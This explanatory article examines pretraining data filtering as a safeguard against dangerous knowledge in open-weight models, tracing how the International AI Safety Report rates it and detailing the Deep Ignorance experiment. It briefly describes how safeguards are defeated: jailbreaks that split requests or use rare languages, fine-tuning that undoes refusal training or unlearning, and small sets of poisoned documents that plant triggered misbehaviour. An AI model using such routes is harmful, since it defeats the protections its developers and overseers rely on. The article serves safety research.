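# Pretraining data filtering in the International AI Safety Report and the work of government AI safety institutes

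## How pretraining data filtering works and who assesses it

Pretraining data filtering is a safety method in which developers remove text on dangerous subjects, such as making biological weapons, from an AI model's training data so that the model does not learn about them. Most other safeguards leave the knowledge in the model and try to stop users from accessing it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

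The International AI Safety Report (the Report) and government institutes assess pretraining data filtering from outside the AI companies. The Report is a recurring survey of research on advanced AI, written by independent experts with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The institutes test AI models and study safeguards. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has also taken part in filtering experiments.

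### Pretraining and what a model knows

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input text into an output text. The second edition of the Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. The second stage is pretraining, the largest stage of training. A language model processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but does not yet suit any particular use. The third stage, post-training, includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. In the last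 three stages developers build the model into a product such as a chatbot, release it and keep it up to date. Filtering is part of the first stage and affects what the model learns in the second.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) measured how closely a model's ability to answer plain factual questions follows its pretraining data. The researchers took quiz questions with known answers and counted the pretraining documents that mention the same people, places or things as each question and its answer. The more such documents there were, the more often the model answered correctly. This held across several sets of questions, several training datasets and models of up to 176 billion parameters. The researchers found the link to be causal as well as correlational. Filtering relies on this causal link, because it means that removing the relevant documents should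 lower accuracy.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web-scale training text as following a steep power law, in which most items of knowledge appear infrequently. Expert knowledge about weapons is probably among the rare items. If so, a developer can remove much of it by removing a small share of the documents, leaving the model few others to learn it from.

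The 2022 results also suggest two weaknesses in filtering. Larger models were better at learning rare facts, so a few documents that slip past a filter may matter more as models grow. The researchers also found that models depended less on their pretraining when given relevant documents along with the question, a method called retrieval. They proposed retrieval as a way to make up for missing knowledge, but it can also supply knowledge that a developer removed on purpose, because a filter controls only what goes into the weights, not what a search tool fetches or a user pastes in. Quiz questions also differ greatly from laboratory work. A model might still piece together a dangerous procedure from general biology, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the capabilities that emerge.

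### Checking documents against a threshold

The developer decides which subject to exclude, and a program then scores each document in the training data.

The scoring method that takes the least computation is to count how many terms from a word list, such as names of pathogens and laboratory techniques, appear in the document. This is fast but crude, because a newspaper report on an outbreak and a laboratory protocol can share many terms. Developers can instead use a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to belong to the excluded subject. They can also combine the two, using the word list to find suspicious documents and running the slower classifier only on those.

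Either way, the developer has to choose a threshold *t*. The program removes every document *d* whose score *s(d)* is at least *t* and keeps the rest for pretraining. Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless virology, while raising it keeps more of both. Because the scores don't perfectly separate dangerous documents from harmless ones at the scale of the web, no threshold avoids both kinds of error.

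The Report mostly uses the term "data curation", which is broader than filtering because it also covers deleting duplicates, balancing topics and sources, and reducing copyright and privacy violations. In its overview of safeguards, however, the Report describes data curation as removing harmful data to keep a model from learning dangerous capabilities, which is filtering. A "content filter" is a separate program that checks what users type and what the model answers, not the training data.

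### The other safeguards

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus. Developers can prevent a useful answer in several ways, which act at different points.

The most familiar method is refusal training, which is part of post-training. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they rated well, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on the model and train it to withstand them. The instructions for growing the virus are still in the weights, though, and users keep finding ways to extract such information. For example, they split a request into innocent-looking steps or write it in a language that is scarce in the training data. Bengio and colleagues mention one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks of this general kind,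 usually called "jailbreaks", on leading models.

In unlearning, developers train the finished model to suppress what it knows about such viruses. This is much cheaper than pretraining again on cleaner data, and it targets the knowledge itself. But the suppression has often proved shallow, and unlearning can damage the model's other abilities.

Content filters block questions to a model or its answers, without changing the model itself. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they note that filters require extra computing and are somewhat vulnerable to attack. Filters work only if the developer, or someone who shares the developer's aims, runs the system.

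A filtered model should have little hazardous knowledge for users to extract, whatever they type, but that also makes it less useful to everyone else who needs the subject. A company can switch off a content filter for a vaccine laboratory it trusts, but that doesn't help if the model never learned the material. Developers also have to decide what to filter before months of expensive computing, and a developer who regrets the decision has to train the model on the missing material afterwards or start again. Developers who can use several of these safeguards generally do, following the principle of defence in depth, because one may work where another fails.

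### Why open weights change the comparison

A company that keeps its weights private can use every safeguard on this list, but many of them stop being effective once it publishes the weights. A content filter is separate software, so a user with a private copy of the model can leave it out. Refusal training changes the weights through fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can reverse it. Developers have tried to design fine-tuning that resists such tampering, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, current versions can be undone in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

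The developer also cannot fix the problem later. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies remain on private machines and nobody can make their owners install a corrected version. Any protections for an open-weight model therefore have to be in place when it is released.

Filtering has an advantage because fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge that the model never learned in pretraining. An attacker has to find the missing material, which may still be on the internet, and train the model on it. Filtering's value as a safeguard depends on how much data, computing and skill this takes. Researchers use the term tamper resistance for the amount of modification that a safeguard withstands before it fails, which only experiments can measure.

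Developers could avoid all this by not publishing weights, but that would mean losing the benefits of open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers can inspect these models, people with little money can adapt them to minority languages or medical notes, and users can keep sensitive data on their own computers. In early 2026 they put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so their capabilities are considerable. Closed weights can also be stolen. There was no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but research suggested that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would get the model without its content filters, but any gap in its knowledge left by data filtering would remain.

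### The International AI Safety Report

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The attending countries agreed to support a shared review of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. Under the founding statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the experts were to summarise existing research without producing any of their own or making policy or regulatory recommendations. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, as the inspiration.

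An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 96 contributing experts. The second full edition, of February 2026, had more than 100 and covers evidence published before December 2025. Shorter Key Updates appear in between. (Bengio also co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, whose preliminary findings Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) covered in July. It is a separate body.)

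A team of over 30 wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior academic advisers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which all make the kind of model the report assesses. The American government had a nominee on the panel in 2025, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries.

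None of these reviewers can veto any of the text. Under the rules of procedure for the first report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair had the final decision on content, including wording. Panel members who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. The drafters expected to revise these rules before later reports, and the 2026 edition describes a slightly different arrangement in which the writing team, under the Chair, "jointly had full discretion". In both versions the government nominees advise but do not approve the text, whereas at the IPCC governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

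A favourable sentence about filtering in the Report is the writers' judgement of the published research. It is not a recommendation to filter, since the Report makes no specific policy recommendations. It does not commit any government either. According to a disclaimer at the front, the Report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, the individual contributors or the governments that supported the work.

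UK AISI provides the Report's secretariat together with Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and also helped run one of the filtering experiments that the Report draws on. The secretariat's duties under the 2024 rules were largely administrative, though they included coordinating edits after the panel's feedback and advising the Chair on how to make the text suit a policy audience. Agreement between the Report and UK AISI about filtering should therefore not count as two fully independent opinions, although the overlap is not evidence that the assessment is biased.

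### The institutes and their standing

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, often before release, and research risks and safeguards. Britain launched the first at Bletchley as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

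Neither institute is a regulator, so neither can license a model, forbid its release or fine a developer who ignores its advice. Their access to unreleased models has always depended on cooperation. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reports that countries and companies at Bletchley "agreed to collaborate" on testing. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the most advanced models, which CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) describes as voluntary and unpublished. A developer may therefore reject an institute's recommendation to filter pretraining data, unless a legislature or a regulator makes it a rule.

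No law establishes the American centre, though a House committee approved a bill to do so in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It was still working publicly on methods. Later that month, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invited comments on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that a person gets from an AI system.

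## What the International AI Safety Report says about filtering

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report did not discuss pretraining data filtering in its section on training safer models. In November 2025, the Report called the method promising. The February 2026 edition said that filtering can prevent adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model further to remove its safeguards or teach it something harmful, 10 times more effectively than defences added after training. In another chapter, the same edition included filtering in a list of safeguards and warned that many of them lack thorough testing.

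Most of the report's favourable wording about filtering depends on one experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered the pretraining data of language models and tested how well the resulting models resisted tampering.

### Before November 2025

The technical safeguards chapter of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) opens with the general conclusion that many methods reduce risk, but existing methods are not enough to prove that a system is safe. This applies equally to filtering, and the later editions contain similar warnings.

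The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report has a section on training "more trustworthy" models that covers human feedback, adversarial training and unlearning, but not filtering. The report notes that developers use very little human feedback compared with the trillions of data points in pretraining, so feedback may not fully remove the harmful knowledge that a model acquires there. An obvious response is to keep that knowledge out of the pretraining data, but the report does not propose this. It also says that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might help to find dangerous material in training data at a scale that human reviewers could not manage.

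The International AI Safety Report discusses unlearning, rather than filtering, as a way to remove knowledge from a model. It criticizes current unlearning techniques because they often suppress harmful information without removing it, so an attacker could restore a capability the model appears to lack. It also questions whether unlearning a harmful skill would be enough if the model could still combine harmless skills and knowledge to do the same task, a doubt that applies to filtering too.

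Timing explains part of the omission. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, months before *Safety Pretraining* (2025) and *Deep Ignorance*, which they later cited. But filtering was not new by then. The February 2026 edition cites work on it from 2021, 2022 and 2024, which dealt mainly with toxic text and images. In 2025, researchers began testing filtering on knowledge relevant to weapons and on models that attackers could modify.

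The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025), from October, was about capabilities and risks. Safeguards had to wait for the next one.

### The Second Key Update

In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) opened their review of training safeguards with filtering. They described it as a way to stop models from developing undesired capabilities, and wrote that such techniques "show promise". The heading above the passage is more guarded, with training techniques said to "sometimes" prevent harmful capabilities from developing.

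The report cites three studies for filtering, all on language models, and they are not equally good evidence. *Safety Pretraining* built a filter by having two existing language models sort a sample of web text into five levels of safety risk, then training smaller classifiers on the labelled text to score the rest with less compute. But according to *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025), a paper that proposes filtering in repeated rounds, *Safety Pretraining* combined this with rewritten training text and refusal training, so its overall result doesn't show the effect of filtering alone. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, is a strange choice because *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists a 2025 paper by Wallace and colleagues, apparently the same one, among those that found limits to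 data curation. The support for filtering therefore comes mostly from the third study, *Deep Ignorance*.

The report says emerging evidence suggests that filtering may be better at preventing complex harmful behaviours, such as helping to develop weapons, than at eliminating simple ones, such as producing offensive text. It gives no reason for the difference. A plausible one is that help with a weapon requires many specialised facts, which a model can learn only from documents on the subject, whereas ordinary text contains everything a model needs to produce an insult. The evidence is thin, though. The report takes the good result from *Deep Ignorance* and the poor one from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by Li and colleagues. These are separate experiments with different aims, and neither directly compares complex and simple harms, so the report's cautious wording ("suggests",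 "may") seems about right.

The Key Update also warns that developers cannot easily ensure they have removed all harmful material, because the datasets are so large. It cites a 2021 survey by Paullada and colleagues of how researchers build datasets, which predates the datasets behind current models. The problem has presumably grown since. The Key Update also reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it receives particular prompts, regardless of the model's size. This means that a tiny share of the data can have a noticeable effect, so harmful material that filters miss could matter. But attackers design such documents for the purpose, so the finding doesn't mean that 250 stray virology papers would teach a model to make a virus.

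The passage's last caveat is that safety trades off against usefulness. Strong coding skills, for example, help both ordinary programmers and people who attack computer systems, so a developer has commercial reasons not to limit them. This trade-off probably applies to filtering too, but the two studies cited here don't test this. *Safety Tax* (2025) measures how much safety training reduces a reasoning model's abilities, and *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025) deals with groups of AI systems working together.

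Bengio and colleagues returned to filtering in their discussion of open-weight models. They reported that attackers can reverse unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples, and cited *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering can prevent misuse "more robustly". They also described technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall.

### The data curation passage of February 2026

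The February 2026 edition lists 17 technical safeguards in a table, with a description, a favourable remark and a drawback for each. Bengio and colleagues wrote that data curation methods "can be useful", including for making open-weight models that lack harmful capabilities and resist harmful fine-tuning. The drawbacks listed are curation errors and the difficulty of curating data at scale. Besides *Deep Ignorance* and the Paullada survey, they cited *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation* (2024) by Liu and colleagues.

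A longer passage after the table contains verdicts of three different strengths. The firmest, stated without a hedge, is that filtering "is an effective mitigation" against some undesired capabilities. For this the writers cited the Liu paper; GLIDE (2022), an image generator by Nichol and colleagues; *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024) by Longpre and colleagues, which measures, among other things, how toxicity filters affect language models; and another source that they also cited on nudity in the training data of image generators. They did not cite *Deep Ignorance*. Because the plainest statement in the series is based on research on images and on the general quality and safety of text, it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding about weapons.

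*Deep Ignorance* supports the next, weaker verdict that filtering "shows promise" for making models more reliably safe, including by making open-weight models more resistant to tampering. The list of obstacles between the two verdicts is longer than November's and includes cost, filtering errors, damage to the quality of the dataset, the many languages of the internet, cultural bias in moderation, and the dependence of harm on context. Its sources include the Paullada survey again, a study of detoxifying language models by Welbl and colleagues (2021) and an audit of multilingual web data by Kreutzer and colleagues (2022). The list no longer explicitly includes November's warning that some harmful material will remain, though "filtering errors" could include it.

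The account of where filtering works also changed. The November text distinguished complex harms, which it said filtering handles well, from simple ones. The February text says filtering "seems to be more effective" when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. Synthesising one particular toxin, for example, is a complex task but a narrow subject, so filtering should handle it well under the November wording, while the February wording leaves that in doubt.

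For the disappointing results, the Report still cites the Li paper on toxic text and adds *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) by Wei and colleagues. The Wei paper is about models trained on biological data, which "narrower behaviours" describes poorly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which has the same title as a 2025 paper cited in this passage of the Report, is clearer. It says filtering builds more durable safeguards when it covers entire fields of science or engineering, but not when it targets simple tendencies such as toxicity, or niche scientific topics. The Li paper is an example of the simple tendencies and the Wei paper of the niche topics, but the Report groups both under "narrower behaviours".

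A developer deciding what to remove will probably take "narrower behaviours" to mean something like rudeness, and may conclude that a small, precise filter for the most dangerous virology would work well. But if filtering fails on niche topics, the developer would have to remove much more of biology to get the benefit, and would lose more harmless knowledge.

The wording also changed slightly, from *pretraining* data in the November passage to mostly *training* data in the February one. A diagram beside the February passage shows data curation in both pretraining and fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* is a study of pretraining, so its favourable findings don't automatically carry over to fine-tuning. Cleaning a fine-tuning dataset takes far fewer resources, but it does nothing about what the model has already learned.

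### "10 times more effectively"

The report's strongest claim for filtering appears in the section on open-weight models, in a short list of measures developers can take. Bengio and colleagues compared taking "harmful examples" out of the training data with safeguards that developers add later. They wrote that the first approach can "prevent" adversarial fine-tuning "10 times more effectively", though it may also affect beneficial capabilities. They cited only *Deep Ignorance* for both points.

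The sentence gives no unit of effectiveness. Ten times more effective could mean that a tenth as many attacks succeed, or that an attacker needs ten times as much data or computing, and these have very different implications for risk. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* comes closer to describing an experiment. It reports that the filtered models resisted adversarial fine-tuning and outperformed post-training safety methods by more than an order of magnitude. "Prevent" is also too strong, because nobody can stop someone who has downloaded a model from training it further. At best, filtering makes the attacker do more work. "Harmful examples" makes filtering sound more precise than it is, because the same edition attributes the success of filtering to the removal of broad domains.

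Just before this list, the International AI Safety Report says that a key evidence gap is how well technical solutions prevent the misuse of open-weight models in the real world. It names filtering as one of the proposed solutions, along with new training techniques and defences against jailbreaks. It notes that developers have started to adopt such methods and that OpenAI used "some of these techniques" in its gpt-oss models. But attackers can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples, and researchers still find it hard to measure how robust a safeguard is.

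The figure is consistent with the evidence gap because it covers attacks that researchers carried out themselves, while the gap concerns attackers who choose their own methods. It is also unclear how far the doubts about measurement apply to filtering, since their source, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Qi and colleagues (2024), predates *Deep Ignorance*. Still, quoting the figure without the paragraph about the gap gives a much more confident impression than the section does.

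### Pathogen data and biological models

In the chapter on biological and chemical risks, Bengio and colleagues mentioned filtering only briefly, listing "excluding pathogen data from training" alongside other safeguards such as restricting access to high-risk tools, training models to refuse queries about dangerous viruses, and watermarking their outputs. They noted that many of these safeguards "have not been thoroughly tested" and that users can remove them from open-weight models.

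Three of the four sources for the exclusion of pathogen data are about biological models: Evo (2024) by Nguyen and colleagues, its successor Evo 2 (2025) by Brixi and colleagues, and a protein model by Hayes and colleagues (2024). These models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of web text, and people use them to generate new sequences. Excluding viral genomes from their training data is a form of filtering, but it differs from removing articles about viruses from a chatbot's training data, and success with one is weak evidence about the other. The fourth source, *Deep Ignorance*, is about an ordinary language model.

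The warning about testing comes from a commentary by Wang and colleagues (2025), who call for built-in safeguards in biological AI tools. The report applies the warning to the whole list without specifying which items it concerns. There is reason to worry about biological models, since a survey cited in the report found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. The Wei paper, which has less encouraging results on filtering for such models, would have been the natural source here, but the report cites it on this point only in the safeguards chapter, some fifty pages later. Someone who reads only the chapter on biological risks will learn that developers exclude pathogen data, but not that researchers have found limits to this approach.

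The International AI Safety Report says of a mixed list of techniques that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models. This fits refusals and watermarks better than it fits filtering, because fine-tuning alone cannot bring back what a model never learned.

### The claims and their sources

The table lists the main claims about filtering in the two publications that assess it, with each claim's wording and the kind of evidence behind it.

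| Publication | Claim | Wording | Studies cited | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Removing harmful knowledge from pretraining data helps to prevent misuse | "show promise" | *Safety Pretraining*; Wallace and colleagues; *Deep Ignorance* | Language models |
| November 2025 | Filtering works better on complex harms than on simple ones | "may be more effective" | *Deep Ignorance*; Li and colleagues | Language models |
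| November 2025 | Developers cannot easily ensure that they have removed everything | "difficult to ensure" | Paullada and colleagues | Survey |
| November 2025 | Filtering protects open-weight models more robustly | "evidence suggests" | *Deep Ignorance* | Language model |
| February 2026, table of safeguards | Data curation helps, including with open-weight models | "can be useful" | Liu and colleagues; *Deep Ignorance* | Language models |
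| February 2026, safeguards | Filtering works against some undesired capabilities | "is an effective mitigation" | Liu and colleagues; Longpre and colleagues; GLIDE; one further source on images | Language and image models |
| February 2026, safeguards | Large datasets are hard to filter | "can be difficult" | Paullada, Welbl, Kreutzer and their colleagues, among others | Survey, language model, data audit |
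| February 2026, safeguards | Filtering makes open-weight models resist tampering | "shows promise" | *Deep Ignorance* | Language model |
| February 2026, safeguards | Filtering works better on broad domains than on narrow behaviours | "seems to be more effective" | *Deep Ignorance*; Li and colleagues; Wei and colleagues | Language and biological models |
| February 2026, open-weight models | Filtering is 10 times better than later defences against adversarial fine-tuning | "can prevent" | *Deep Ignorance* | Language model |
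| February 2026, biological risks | Developers exclude pathogen data | Listed without a verdict; many on the list "not thoroughly tested" | Evo; Evo 2; Hayes and colleagues; *Deep Ignorance*; Wang and colleagues on testing | Biological models, language model, commentary |

*Deep Ignorance* supports eight of the eleven claims and is the only study behind those about tampering. If a second laboratory failed to reproduce its results, that would undermine nearly all of the Report's claims about filtering and open-weight models, but not its findings on images and toxic text. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, is also in the Report's writing group. The reference lists mark papers from AI companies with an asterisk but have no mark for papers by the Report's own writers.

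The report's biology chapter also cites *Deep Ignorance* for a sentence about major developers' controls for refusing harmful requests, which are a different safeguard, so a citation of the paper isn't always evidence about filtering.

### Filtering compared with other safeguards

Bengio and colleagues never rank the safeguards, but their remarks in the February table allow a rough comparison. They called content filters "very effective" at reducing accidental harm and misuse, and adversarial training "effective" at making models resist misuse. They described unlearning as "targeted" and said data curation "can be useful". On this wording alone, pretraining data filtering belongs in the lower half, roughly level with unlearning.

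The section on open-weight models rates filtering well above the defences that developers add after training. This is compatible with the high rating of content filters, which holds only while the developer controls the system. The remarks in the table are also based on different aims. A content filter that stops most careless or casual misuse deserves to be called very effective even if a skilled attacker can get past it.

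The clearest comparison is with unlearning, which, like filtering, aims to leave a model without certain knowledge. The International AI Safety Report found in January 2025 that unlearning often only suppresses knowledge, and added in November that fewer than 100 examples can undo the unlearning. In February it was slightly more favorable, stating that unlearning can make models "substantially safer", a stronger claim than any in its own table, but it still described unlearning as hard to do robustly. Both the November and February publications rate filtering as more durable than unlearning.

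Adversarial training is harder to compare with data filtering. The February edition describes it as almost ubiquitous in the most advanced models, but it often fails. According to figures from AI developers in both publications, attackers who get ten attempts to get malicious instructions past a model still succeed about half the time. Those attacks work through the text the model receives, whereas the favourable evidence on data filtering is about changes to the weights. No edition has a test of both methods against the same attack, and none compares data filtering with content filters in numbers. The "10 times" figure is the only quantitative comparison between data filtering and anything else in these passages, and it covers only adversarial fine-tuning.

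Most developers don't have to choose only one method. The International AI Safety Report recommends no single method and describes defence in depth as the way to cope with the flaws in each.

### Is "endorsement" a fair word?

The International AI Safety Report lists filtering among the things developers can do, but does not recommend it. Both publications state at the front that neither the Report nor its Expert Advisory Panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach.

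The International AI Safety Report also partly endorses filtering in the sense of judging it favourably as science. It says that filtering can work, and it went from leaving filtering out of a whole section on training to giving it the most impressive number in the discussion of open-weight models. But it attaches a condition or a hedge nearly every time: filtering is effective against *some* capabilities, *shows promise*, and *seems* to work better on broad domains. Neither the highlights of the November update nor the February list of key developments since the previous edition includes filtering, so the report evidently does not count it among the year's main results.

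The February safeguards section also ends by warning policymakers that scientists' understanding is still developing and that "best practices are not yet established". It would be unfair to read this as an objection to filtering in particular, since the warning applies to technical safeguards in general, including adversarial training and content filters, which have been in use much longer. But it does mean that the Report can't be cited as authority for calling filtering an industry standard. The Report adds that even an effective safeguard does not ensure safety by itself, because developers differ in whether and how they use it.

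The International AI Safety Report appears to consider filtering a promising way to keep broad areas of dangerous knowledge out of open-weight language models, mainly on the strength of one experiment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), among others, goes further, crediting work on pretraining data with "strong safeguards" against harmful tendencies as well as harmful capabilities. The Report found the evidence for filtering comparatively weak for tendencies such as toxicity.

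## The Deep Ignorance experiment

Researchers from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds and studies open-weight models, trained the same language model several times from scratch, with and without documents related to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The filtered models learned some of it, but still scored below the unfiltered model after the longest attempt. Filtering gave very little protection when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt.

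*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) first appeared in August 2025. The researchers revised it in February 2026 and published it at that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. The conference version keeps the headline results, including the claim to beat earlier defences by more than an order of magnitude. The changes seem to be mostly in the arrangement, such as covering combined defences together with tampering instead of in a separate section. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering and training, and Stephen Casper of UK AISI led the work on rival defences and attacks, so the institute did much of the testing.

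### Building the filter

The researchers needed examples of a subject before they could filter it out. They took these from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, is a proxy benchmark, meaning that its questions cover harmless facts and techniques that someone working on a biological weapon would probably also know. WMDP-Bio comes with 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

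The first screen is a word list. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out specialised terms from the 24,453 papers, and a second pass kept only those judged relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that are common throughout biology, which left 6,178. A program then searched every training document for these terms. The 91.58% of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of them went straight into the training data.

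The list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch in a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages. But only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the target subject.

The second screen is a classifier that checks only the flagged documents. To build it, the researchers trained a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled examples. These included the scientific papers, Llama's rewrites of those papers as lectures, exams and articles, and ordinary web pages that Llama had labelled. The researchers set the threshold at a probability of 0.0105, so the classifier would remove even a document with a 98% chance of being harmless.

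The researchers also trained a model with a threshold of 0.5. At that setting, the two screens together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the word list removes by itself. They left this model out of their main tests, so the paper doesn't show how much protection such a light filter would give.

The main tests use two filters that differ only during annealing, the last part of training, which uses a smaller amount of higher-quality text.

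| Filter | Pretraining documents | Annealing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Filter | Word list alone removes 8.42% | Word list alone removes 9.36% |
| Weak Filter | Word list alone removes 8.42% | Word list and classifier remove 4.96% |

In both cases, only the word list filters the main body of pretraining data. The classifier is used only in annealing, and only in the Weak Filter. Most descriptions of the experiment nevertheless emphasise the two-stage pipeline. The word list alone removes around 8–9% of the dataset, and a lot of that material was irrelevant. But *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, a University of Oxford press release from August 2025, gives the same percentage and says that word lists and a classifier together allowed the team to remove "only the relevant materials".

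Even with the classifier, the Weak Filter removed some odd documents. A random sample of its removals from the annealing data includes a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. The researchers acknowledge that their false-positive rates are probably high. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they did not measure the filters' accuracy on the actual training data because this would have required labelling a very large number of documents.

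### What filtering cost

The researchers estimate the computing needed to train one model as

*C* = 8.32 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, this gives about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Running both screens on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of that. The Weak Filter took 0.61%. About two-thirds of the larger figure went on having Llama write and label examples for the classifier, which a developer has to do only once per subject.

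Filtering's overhead is larger when measured in hardware time. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. If the filtering run kept all 80 chips reserved, it used almost a fifth as much chip time as training, presumably because the chips were idle for much of the run. That overhead is still manageable, particularly as a developer can filter a dataset once and train many models on it. Filtering should also take less chip time relative to training for bigger models, because the compute it needs depends on the amount of text and not on *P*.

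### The models

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and use the design of Pythia, an earlier family of EleutherAI models. The researchers trained them on 500 billion tokens of English web text, about 410 million documents, and then on 50 billion tokens for annealing. Half of the annealing data was also web text, and the rest was mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer examples. The researchers included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would learn the biology they wanted the filtered models to lack.

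Removing documents leaves less text to train on, which could by itself make a model worse. To avoid this, the researchers repeated some of the remaining documents until the filtered models had also processed 550 billion tokens. For the Weak Filter, they replaced the removed annealing documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science about the same. EleutherAI's summary of the paper, *Deep Ignorance*, notes that all other settings were identical, so the researchers could attribute differences between the models to the data.

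The *Deep Ignorance* models are weak, even for their size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, scores 72% on WMDP-Bio, while the researchers stopped training once their unfiltered model had passed 50%. They spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. The models are also base models, not trained to hold a conversation.

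### How much the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four possible answers each, so guessing gives 25%. But it is possible to score higher without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, and three other language models all got the same 405 questions right without seeing the question. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. The "robust" version leaves out those 405 questions. The "cloze" version never shows the model the four options side by side and instead measures the probability it assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, which makes it harder to succeed by comparing the options.

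| Version of WMDP-Bio | Guessing | Unfiltered | Weak Filter | Strong Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 25% | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Robust, 868 questions | 25% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Cloze, 1,076 questions | 25% | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |

EleutherAI says the best filters lowered WMDP-Bio scores to nearly random chance. That is right for the cloze version. On the robust version, the unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance and the filtered models score 9 or 10 points above, so filtering removed only about half of the advantage over guessing.

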